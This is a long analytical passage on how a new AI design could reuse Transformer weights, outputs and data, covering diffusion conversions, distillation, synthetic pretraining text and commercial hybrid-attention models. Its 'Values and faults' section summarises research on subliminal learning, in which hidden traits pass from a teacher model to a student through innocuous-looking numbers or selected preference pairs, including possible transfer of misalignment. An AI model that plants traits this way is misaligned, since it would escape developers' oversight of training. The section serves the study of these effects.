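Sigma writes a block of 32 tokens by starting from pure noise ($\alpha=0$) and refining all 32 together over many steps. It then picks the most probable token for each position. Its new embeddings have 16 numbers each, far fewer than the old ones, so they had to start at random. Nearly everything else came from a trained Transformer, and the new parts make up less than 1% of the parameters.

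Yang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version in three ways:

- **From scratch.** This worked, but it was the slowest to improve.
- **From inherited weights.** The source was a next-token model trained on a trillion tokens. Training progressed much faster and ended with a lower loss.
- **From inherited weights, with next-token prediction as a constraint.** The model kept practising its old task alongside the new one. Training became more stable. With suitable weighting, even the loss on the diffusion task was lower, and without the constraint the model did worse on all six mathematics and programming tests.

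Starting from old weights therefore gave a better model for the same amount of new training. But the source model had already been trained on a trillion tokens, so the comparison does not show how good the model trained from scratch would have become with the same total amount of training.

Each full training run used just over 300 billion tokens. On Nvidia's GB200 chips, this took about 9,600 chip-hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 19,200 for one with 8 billion. A company with a data centre could finish the larger run in about 19 hours, using 1,000 chips at full efficiency. But 300 billion tokens is 30% of the amount used to train the original model from which the smaller one was converted. In the conversion by Raje and colleagues, the share was less than 1/7,000. Conversion may be possible with less computing, since Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, made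 it up to four times as fast by matching the old network layer by layer.

### Better, or mainly faster?

At its best settings, Sigma slightly outperformed its sources on the same six tests. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6% against 64.7%, and the larger one 71.2% against 69.8%. But these settings used 256 steps for every block of 32 tokens, so the network ran eight times per token, while a next-token model runs once. With 32 steps per block, or one run per token, the averages were 63.4% and 70.2%. Sigma had also received 300 billion tokens of further training that its sources had not, which could explain a gain of about one point.

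Yang and colleagues then distilled Sigma into a version that needs only eight runs per block, or one for every four tokens. The distilled version kept Sigma's scores on school mathematics and one programming test but made more errors on another programming test.

They also combined the two ways of writing. The diffusion part drafts 32 tokens at once, and the next-token part checks them all in a single run. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it would have chosen differently, then adds one of its own. The result is exactly what the next-token part would have written alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced it 3.46 times as fast on average. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), a paper on a related Nvidia model, also recommends this kind of checking. According to the paper, getting close to the theoretical top speed with diffusion alone is still an unsolved problem.

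So far, conversion has mainly made models faster, with quality close to that of their sources. A successor made this way would catch up almost immediately but would not be much more capable. Even if speed counted fully as effective compute, a speedup of 2 to 3.5 times would equal only three to five months of progress at the twentyfold yearly pace used in the two-line model. That estimate is generous, because Yang and colleagues measured speed while serving one request at a time, and a busy server has less idle computing power for drafting tokens that may be discarded.

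### Adding later training without repeating it

Developers train a next-token model further after pretraining. Qin and colleagues found that some of the resulting weight changes can be applied directly to a diffusion model.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original next-token model, and later training raises it to 0.53. Meanwhile, somebody else has converted the original into a diffusion model, which moved the same weight to 0.44. Qin and colleagues add the difference of 0.03 to get 0.47, and do the same for every matching weight:

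$$D_{\text{new}}=D_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(A_{\text{later}}-A_{\text{base}})$$

$A$ stands for the next-token weights and $D$ for the diffusion weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ was chosen on one test for each pair of models and then kept for the other tests. The method requires no training. The table shows its effects in per cent.

| Diffusion model and test | Before | With the added change | With its own later training |
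|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B, competition mathematics | 20.8 | 40.2 | 38.4 |
| Dream 7B, following instructions | 49.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-3B, school mathematics | 59.1 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| DreamReasoner-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 71.7 |

Long reasoning transferred only in part. By themselves, the changes from reinforcement learning on programming changed the scores of a model called DiffuCoder by at most 1.3 points.

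Mixing the two kinds of later training gave the best results. DreamReasoner's score on AIME 2025 rose from 56.7% to 67.1%, above the 60.4% of the next-token model that supplied the change. This is one of the few cases where a converted model clearly outscored its source, although ten points on this exam is only about three problems.

The method's success is surprising because the two kinds of training change the weights in almost unrelated directions. In matched experiments, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Their effects on the network's internal vectors were much more alike.

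Adding a diffusion model's weight changes to the next-token model lowered its score on school mathematics from 62.5% to 56.0%. A likely reason is that the next-token model never went through the conversion, whereas the diffusion model descends from the weights for which the next-token changes were made. Changes from further pretraining, which were 70 to 82 times as large, did not transfer either. A company could therefore reuse its recent fine-tuning almost for free, but would have to repeat any large block of training done after the conversion.

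### Good and bad routes

A masked model usually cannot change a word once it has filled in a blank. To allow revision, Jiang and colleagues replaced tokens with random words instead of blanks. The model has to work out which words are wrong, and it can revise any of them until the last step.

The experiments compared several ways of changing how GPT-2 small generates text, each using 120 billion training tokens in total. Going straight to learning with random words worked about as well as learning to fill in blanks first. Learning with random words first and blanks second worked much worse. Text from that last route had a perplexity of at least 116.3 as measured by GPT-2 large, while a later model made by the direct route reached 97.8. Lower perplexity is better, but the measure can be misleading, since one masked model scored 60.0 with text full of repeated numbers.

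The training formula also mattered. Jiang and colleagues proved that four published losses for diffusion models are versions of one objective. But when they converted the same GPT-2 weights with each loss, using that loss's usual weighting of examples, the best perplexities ranged from 100.7 to 124.7. A laboratory whose first conversion failed could wrongly conclude that old weights are useless for a new method. Both tests used a very small model, so the differences might shrink or grow at larger scale.

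### Old habits

Converted models do not seem to keep writing strictly from left to right. Within a block, Sigma had a weaker left-to-right tendency than masked models, even though it had inherited weights and continued to train on next-token prediction. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) found that a diffusion model related to Google's Gemma 4 could correct its earlier output and write code out of order.

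Qin and colleagues report that adding next-token changes to Dream did not make its writing more left-to-right either. The altered model and the ordinary Dream chose different positions to fill in at only 5.3% of steps, but the ordinary Dream also began as a next-token model.

LLaDA2.0 writes its blocks in order, but its developers chose this for practical reasons. In their tests, the smaller model scored lower and generated text more slowly with blocks of 64 tokens than with blocks of 32.

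Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the choice of starting model matters less with enough training. They started one copy of Sigma from a masked diffusion model instead of a next-token model. Its training loss was lower at first, but this advantage disappeared towards the end of the 300 billion training tokens. Its final test scores were slightly better on average, though it did better on some programming tests and worse on others.

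Inherited weights may limit how good a diffusion model can become. Diffusion models trained from scratch have done worse than converted ones, but Bie and colleagues point out that they also had less data, less mature software and no more than about 8 billion parameters. A fair test would be to train a diffusion model from scratch with as much computation as training and converting the source model took in total. If that model did better than the converted one, Sutton's warning about building on human knowledge would also apply to building on old weights.

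## Experiments with outputs and training data when no weights are shared

The converted models all began with a Transformer's weights. A successor that could not use those weights could still learn from language models' outputs, and from the text and practice tasks that their developers have collected.

### What a teacher's text carries

People write web pages for readers who already know a good deal. A forum post may give the answer to a physics problem but skip the five steps that lead to it. A language model can write out all five, so a student model can learn several small steps instead of one large one. Developers can also ask the language model for exactly the material the student lacks, in any quantity.

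Model-written text can also contain less junk. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper led by researchers at the company Pleias, cites an experiment in which adding seven parts junk to one part useful text cut the useful knowledge a network could store by a factor of 20.

The text a teacher model produces leaves out other words that were nearly as probable, so *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes the full output probabilities as carrying more information than the text.

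Rare things tend to disappear too. Suppose an unusual word belongs on one page in 10,000, and the teacher uses it at exactly that rate. If the teacher writes 10,000 pages, the chance that none contains the word is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}\approx0.37$. In that case, a student trained only on those pages would never learn the word and could not pass it on to its own student. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse.

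### How much computation the outputs save

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by training on the leaders' outputs. It estimates that such companies can come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. It describes the evidence as patchy.

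The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results in per cent. Active parameters are those that a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
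| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

How much computation distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. The estimate for broad abilities relies on looser comparisons. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

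Training the largest student on R1's examples took about $8\times10^{20}$ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a 5,000th of the $4\times10^{24}$ that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. But the students were pretrained language models that could already read, write and do some mathematics. A successor that starts from random weights would have to learn all that as well, so the factor of 5,000 does not apply to it.

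In the two-line model, a fivefold saving would cut the successor's starting distance from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, so with $s=3$ and $g=1.3$ the successor would catch up in 1.9 years instead of 2.35. Inheriting weights as well could save far more, as the conversions of attention layers showed.

Even a fivefold saving may be hard to get. Small student models lose a lot of their teacher's ability, and training on outputs can produce a model that does well mainly on the tests its developers had in mind. Companies can also keep their best models private. Epoch AI doubts that outputs alone can teach a model to reason across many kinds of task, so the model's developers would probably still need their own reinforcement learning environments.

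### When a teacher stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the value of a teacher changes with the size of the training run. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' output probabilities. This formula predicted their losses to within about 1%:

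$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and the teacher on human text. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results.

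The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger and is trained on more text, so a very capable student ends up with a loss close to its teacher's. The teacher's size matters only through $L_T$, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predict text equally well.

A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but increases the amount the formula adds to it, because such a teacher is hard for a much weaker student to imitate. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how well the two networks can learn, not just in their sizes.

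In these experiments, distillation beat ordinary training on human text only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. The student's training run also had to stay below a threshold that rose with the student's size.

A successor would meet the condition that a teacher already exists, since there are plenty of language models. Its early training runs would also be fairly small, so a teacher could help while it was still too weak to attract interest. This benefit would disappear as the runs grew. A method that learned from raw text much better than a Transformer would probably stop benefiting from its teacher sooner, but these experiments didn't test that because every network in them was a Transformer.

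### Mixing model-written and human text

Developers can also give a student both kinds of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out how much this helps. They had a language model rewrite web pages, either in clear prose or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters.

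Large training runs on a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times as fast as runs on web text alone. Runs on rewritten pages alone were no faster than runs on web text, and runs on textbooks alone were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from cleaning up bad pages, and a successor with access to well-filtered text might gain less.

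Kang and colleagues tested for model collapse over a single generation, in which a new model is trained on an old one's text. They saw no sign of it with rewritten pages, but training on model-written textbooks caused some of the damage the theory predicts. This may be because a rewritten page keeps the subject matter of the human original, while a textbook's subject matter also has to come from the model.

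In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) turned web pages into mathematics problems, lists of questions, tables and tutorials. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on each kind for 21 billion tokens. Training on the best ordinary web collection gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 tests.

| Format | Model-written text only | Half model-written, half web text |
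|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Web text mainly restored common sense. On a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, models trained partly on tables scored 7.66, compared with 9.25 for models trained on web text alone. Ordinary writing often includes everyday facts that people rarely put in tables, such as that people open umbrellas when it rains.

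The best share of model-written text in the training data was about 30% in the experiments by Kang and colleagues and between 60% and 80% in those by Niklaus and colleagues. The results probably differ partly because Kang's team measured how well models predict many kinds of human text, while Niklaus's team used tests of factual knowledge and reading. In both experiments, including some human text was better than including none.

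For training data, the variety of a model's outputs mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3 for mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 finished only about two thirds of its solutions, but its outputs were more varied and made better training data.

All this takes little compute by the standards of AI companies. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens using about 14,700 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, so 1,000 chips could have done it in about 15 hours.

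*It's All Training* comes closest to testing a successor that inherits only outputs. Its models started from random weights and were trained only on synthetic text, about 80 billion tokens that language models had written from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the models would not learn to answer everything confidently.

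A model with 600 million parameters, trained on synthetic data, came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open questions. The existing models in the comparison had trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. Models of the same design that trained on human documents scored 11 to 17 points lower, even after extra training in how to answer questions. But the synthetic model was weak on tests that required broad knowledge of the web, because its sources covered so little of it.

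Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested the same synthetic collection in a shorter run: it scored 10.03, against 13.77 for the best web text. The comparisons used different web collections and different tests, so it is too early to say that a successor could do without human text. A successor would have little need to do without it, since most of that text is already on the web.

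Synthetic text may be most useful when human text is scarce. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) limited a small model to 200 million tokens of web text and added rewritten versions of the same pages. This made the model better at predicting ordinary web text, even though the rewrites were in a different style. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports gains from a similar method that needs no stronger teacher. In these cases the synthetic text helps the student learn more from the human text, and the teacher's own knowledge matters less.

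### Students that do better than their teachers

If a student could far outperform its teacher, distillation could make the jump larger as well as shorten the catch-up time. Researchers call a student outperforming its teacher weak-to-strong generalisation. Busbridge and colleagues saw it in some of their runs, where the student ended with a lower loss than the teacher whose probabilities it had learned from. Their formula can't describe those runs, because it always gives the student a higher loss than the teacher.

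Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its wrong answers vary. A student trained on many of these answers learns that the correct one is the most likely. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will be right every time. But if the teacher makes the same mistake whenever the question comes up, the student will learn that mistake.

Developers can remove some of those consistent mistakes by checking the material. *It's All Training* took about 3,000 mathematics problems, changed the numbers many times and used a program to work out each new answer, so the student learned from answers that did not depend on a language model's arithmetic.

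A model that rewrites training text can also be weaker than the model trained on that text. Niklaus and colleagues trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model partly on text from a rewriter with only 1 billion parameters. The trained model scored 16.85, about the same as the 16.69 it scored with a 27-billion-parameter rewriter. Kang and colleagues likewise found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than one with 8 billion. The original page supplies the facts, so the rewriter only has to rewrite them well.

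These gains are modest, and none of the teachers was the best AI in the world. A successor would enlarge the jump only if it outperformed the leading language models, whose remaining mistakes are harder to find and check.

### How much of past progress was better data

Much of what is called algorithmic progress may be better data. Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but is far more capable. Its developers trained it on much more mathematics, code and other material close to what people want from a model.

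Byrnes tried to estimate the share of data in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He used nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 and training nanochat about \$73, a factor of roughly 600. He guesses that it breaks down like this:

$$600\approx\underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper hardware}}\times\underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithm}}\times\underbrace{2.5}_{\text{fitting the hardware}}\times\underbrace{8}_{\text{better data}}$$

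GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on web pages chosen for their educational value. Excluding cheaper hardware, nanochat is 100 times more efficient than GPT-2. The better data accounts for a factor of 8, or $\log8/\log100\approx45\%$ of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. A newcomer whose methods were as inefficient as those of 2019 would start 100 times less efficient than nanochat with the old data, and 12.5 times less efficient with the new.

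This is one person's guess about one small model. The share could be larger for leading models, because their developers pay experts to write material that nobody can download. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues can't show how large the share is, because all their networks trained on the same text. A direct test would train a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on each year's data, with equal computation.

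If the share is as large as Byrnes thinks, a successor that learns from text would immediately inherit close to half of the software progress since 2019. But it would need access to the data, and a few companies own the expert material. Some of the progress may also be less general than it looks, because "better" data often means data that resembles the tests.

Byrnes does not expect his brain-like successor to gain much from any of this, because it would not learn by imitating text.

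### A learner that has to act

Reinforcement learning environments would suit such a learner better than text, because their automatic scoring works for any kind of system. Davidson, writing for Forethought, describes environments that companies have built from real software, in which an AI must reproduce a complex program that people wrote. A learner of any design could practise there if it could read the instructions and operate a computer.

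Environments are also less limited by human ability than written examples. A worked solution shows only what its author could do, but checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Davidson points out that experts already build environments in which AI produces better work than a person could demonstrate.

The existing environments would be a poor place to begin, however, because developers made them for language models that already know English, programming and a great deal about the world. A learner that knew none of this might never earn a reward, as in the problem with twenty steps. It would first need a long series of easier tasks, or some way to learn what humans know by reading. Most of the environments Davidson describes also involve software. He gives operating factory machines as an example of a skill that existing data may not cover.

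Even so, environments could help developers choose a learning method. Davidson argues that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks but learning algorithms transfer well. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both games. The developers of a new learner could therefore use thousands of simulated office tasks to find which version of their algorithm learns fastest, even if they then discarded everything it had learned. In the two-line model, this would increase $s$, the speed of improvement, but barely change $d$, the starting distance.

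### Values and faults

A student model of any design can learn a false date or a prejudice that its teacher writes down. Language models can also pass on traits that a reader would not find in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments, published in 2025. In these, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a second copy of the model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy often chose cats.

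The explanation by Cloud and colleagues depends on shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's preference changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. If the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

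$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, even if the teacher's outputs are only numbers. In a network with different starting weights, the same change $\Delta$ would not have the same meaning, and might have none.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal vectors in a particular direction, and that training on the numbers teaches the student a similar shift. Different models represent cats by different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict its own numbers is of little use for predicting another model's.

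The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues passed on a preference for wolves through numbers, using a training method that adds a small set of new weights to a frozen model. At one setting, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When they removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the numbers, the share fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

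Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on that last point in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights, and also showed that it can pass between models that share no starting weights. The table covers training on numbers alone, with two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. It shows how many runs gave the student a stronger preference than any control student had, and how much the preference typically rose in those runs.

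| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely have put the figure for Pythia and OLMo above about 4%, so the effect is real but weak.

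Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But much of this signal was poorly hidden, because the teacher gave bears a slightly higher probability throughout, even in text that never mentioned them. When Tang and colleagues left the names of animals out of the probabilities, transfer dropped sharply, and from one Pythia model to a larger one it almost vanished.

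Hidden traits can also reach a different model through the choice of training examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and keeps the pairs for which a secret instruction most strengthens a teacher model's preference for the better answer. A student trained on these pairs acquires the trait that the instruction described, even if it is a different model from the teacher.

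The successors closest to existing language models are therefore the most likely to pick up their traits this way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student whose starting weights are close to those of a misaligned teacher could acquire its misalignment from harmless text. The converted hybrid models fit that description, though these experiments did not test them. A new design that learned only from filtered text would probably pick up much less, but the evidence is limited because the experiments used only Transformers and most of the traits were as simple as a favourite animal.

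Good traits would be equally hard to pass on by accident. A language model's developers may have trained it to be honest or to accept correction, but a very different successor would not acquire those habits just by learning mathematics from its answers. It might not acquire them from reading about honesty either, if it treats text as information rather than something to imitate. Its developers would have to train it to behave well, using a method that works for the new design.

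## What AI companies have reused, and who has access

The attention-layer conversions were research projects on small models, but several AI companies now offer hybrid models as products. Their technical reports show what a company keeps and what it rebuilds when it already has data, chips and its own trained model.

### New weights, inherited data

All the hybrids below are mixtures of experts. They divide each feed-forward layer into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token.

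| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share of attention layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (largest version) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 25% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 21% |

The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 attention layers. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* reports the same three-to-one ratio for K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba layers and 6 attention layers, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that Nvidia kept so few attention layers to generate text faster.

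Three teams independently settled on three linear layers for each attention layer, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A model with equal numbers of each wastes memory, and one with a seven-to-one ratio loses recall. In Qwen3.5, removing the attention layers multiplied perplexity by about 82, and removing the linear layers multiplied it by more than 35,000. The teams' agreement fits Hanson's prediction that AI designs converge. It should also make the next company's switch easier, because much of the software for one hybrid will suit another.

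Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Nano and the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra rather than converting an older Transformer. It used 25 trillion tokens for Nano (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025) and 20 trillion for Ultra (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on more data than the Qwen3 models and enlarged the vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*. With the larger vocabulary, the old embeddings would no longer have matched the new tokens one for one.

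A conversion like the one by Raje and colleagues costs about a 4,000th as much as pretraining, but it is meant only to recover the old model's performance. A company replacing its best product usually also wants newer data, a different model size and better training methods.

Alibaba did use a conversion as one step in training its next model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Late in pretraining, the team replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention, which uses only the most relevant parts of a text. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the team first trained a small selector on about 2 billion tokens to predict which passages received the most weight under full attention. They then trained the whole network to work with the passages the selector picked.

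The clearest inheritance in these models is text that other companies' models generated. For Nano, Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rewrite pages from 110 snapshots of the web, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. A larger Qwen3 model generated 4.3 million science questions with worked answers, and DeepSeek-R1 generated solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

To train Ultra, Nvidia added recordings of other models performing tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and models from MiniMax, Zhipu AI and OpenAI ran long web searches. These models all have open weights, meaning anyone can download them.

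Small amounts of such material can have large effects. Nvidia added questions that a Qwen3 model had written from Wikipedia to the training data for an unfinished version of Nano, and its score on a test of factual knowledge rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. Before any chat training, the finished Nano also scored higher on most academic tests than the Qwen model that had rewritten its web pages. Neither was among the best models in the world, so Nano's lead over a model that helped train it was not a jump in what AI could do.

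### Lower costs, but no jump

Alibaba's results let readers compare a hybrid with the company's previous flagship, Qwen3-Max. The last column gives the best score among GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models when Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3.5 | Best of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 87.4 | 88.4 | 92.4 |
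| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 93.3 | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.9 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 68.7 | 68.7 | 74.0 |
| Tool Decathlon (using software tools) | 18.8 | 38.3 | 43.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (working by typed commands) | 22.5 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

Scores in science, mathematics and programming barely changed. Scores on tasks that require operating a computer roughly doubled but remained below those of the best rivals. Alibaba Cloud credits the gains from later training mainly to a large expansion of reinforcement learning environments, which a pure Transformer could also have used.

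Speed changed much more. Qwen3.5 generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max at a text length of 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast at 256,000. Some of this comes from its smaller size, so a better comparison is with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters to Qwen3.5's 17 billion. Qwen3.5 is 3.5 times as fast as that model at 32,000 tokens and 7.2 times as fast at 256,000. The computation per token due to model size is the same at any text length, so the doubling of the speed advantage must come mostly from the new layers.

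Nvidia reports that Ultra generates text 5.9 times as fast as Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, with similar scores. It is only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, another hybrid. Nvidia ran Ultra on its own software and the other models on a different program, so the design accounts for only part of these differences.

Kimi (2026) estimates that K3's training turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the training of K2, a 2025 model. The estimate includes gains from better data and training methods. At the twentyfold yearly pace used in the two-line model, a 2.5-fold gain takes less than four months. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on one independent index in July 2026, compared with 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.9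 for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their models, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could also be hybrids.

Alibaba's largest efficiency gain came after it had switched to hybrids. Before chat training, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat the largest Qwen3.5 on 8 of 14 tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others, using about a ninth of the training computation. The models came out about six months apart, so the reduction is equivalent to about 80-fold a year, slightly faster than the industry-wide catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times a year that an earlier study found. Both models have one attention layer in four, so the gain must come from other changes, such as a new training algorithm, better settings and a large table of stored vectors for short phrases.

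The same team also tested the switch itself by training three models from scratch, each with 3 billion active parameters and 480 billion tokens of training data. One used full attention in every layer. The other two kept it in a quarter of their layers and used either Gated DeltaNet or sliding-window attention in the rest. Sliding-window attention limits how far back each token can attend, in this case to 128 tokens. On nine tests, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%, the sliding-window hybrid 51.2%, and the full-attention model 49.9%.

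Each run took nearly $10^{22}$ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. At that scale, the hybrid learned more from the same text and ran faster. Testing whether the advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, would require repeating the comparison at several sizes.

### A return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax combined linear attention with full attention in an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, but found a hidden drawback in its hybrids. The model's successor, M2, has 229.9 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers.

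In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of M2, writes that the hybrid looked as good as a Transformer in small experiments, judged by the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and MATH. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them. But they could not tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

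MiniMax also tried to convert M2 itself into a sliding-window hybrid. The team continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, with several arrangements of the layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding frequent words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
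| Finding frequent words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a language described in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

After further training, the hybrid scored higher on some tasks, such as simulated customer service for a shop (67.5 against 62.3), and much lower on others, such as customer service for a telephone company (21.0 against 32.5).

Sun traces the failure to the inherited weights. Parts of the attention layers learn early in pretraining to look up distant information, and later training can hardly change them. The team could have kept those parts as full attention, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all. This is the best evidence from a company that inherited weights can hold back a new design, as Sutton would expect.

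It also raises a doubt about the successful conversions. Raje and colleagues tested retrieval on up to 32,000 tokens, a length at which MiniMax's hybrid also looked perfect. Their student models use Gated DeltaNet, which carries information over any distance, so they may do better on longer texts than a model with a sliding window. Alibaba's comparison has a similar gap, because most of its nine tests are the kind that misled MiniMax. However, the finished Qwen3.5 matched its predecessor on reasoning over long texts.

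Software was the other reason for going back. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a text is a few thousand tokens long. Sun writes that in practice it often leaves chips idle while they wait for data from memory, needs more precise arithmetic, and works badly with existing methods for reusing earlier computations. Moonshot had this last problem with K3 and had to write new software, which it contributed to an open-source project. An early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing its low-level programs for the chips, so a model with a new design can already help build its own software.

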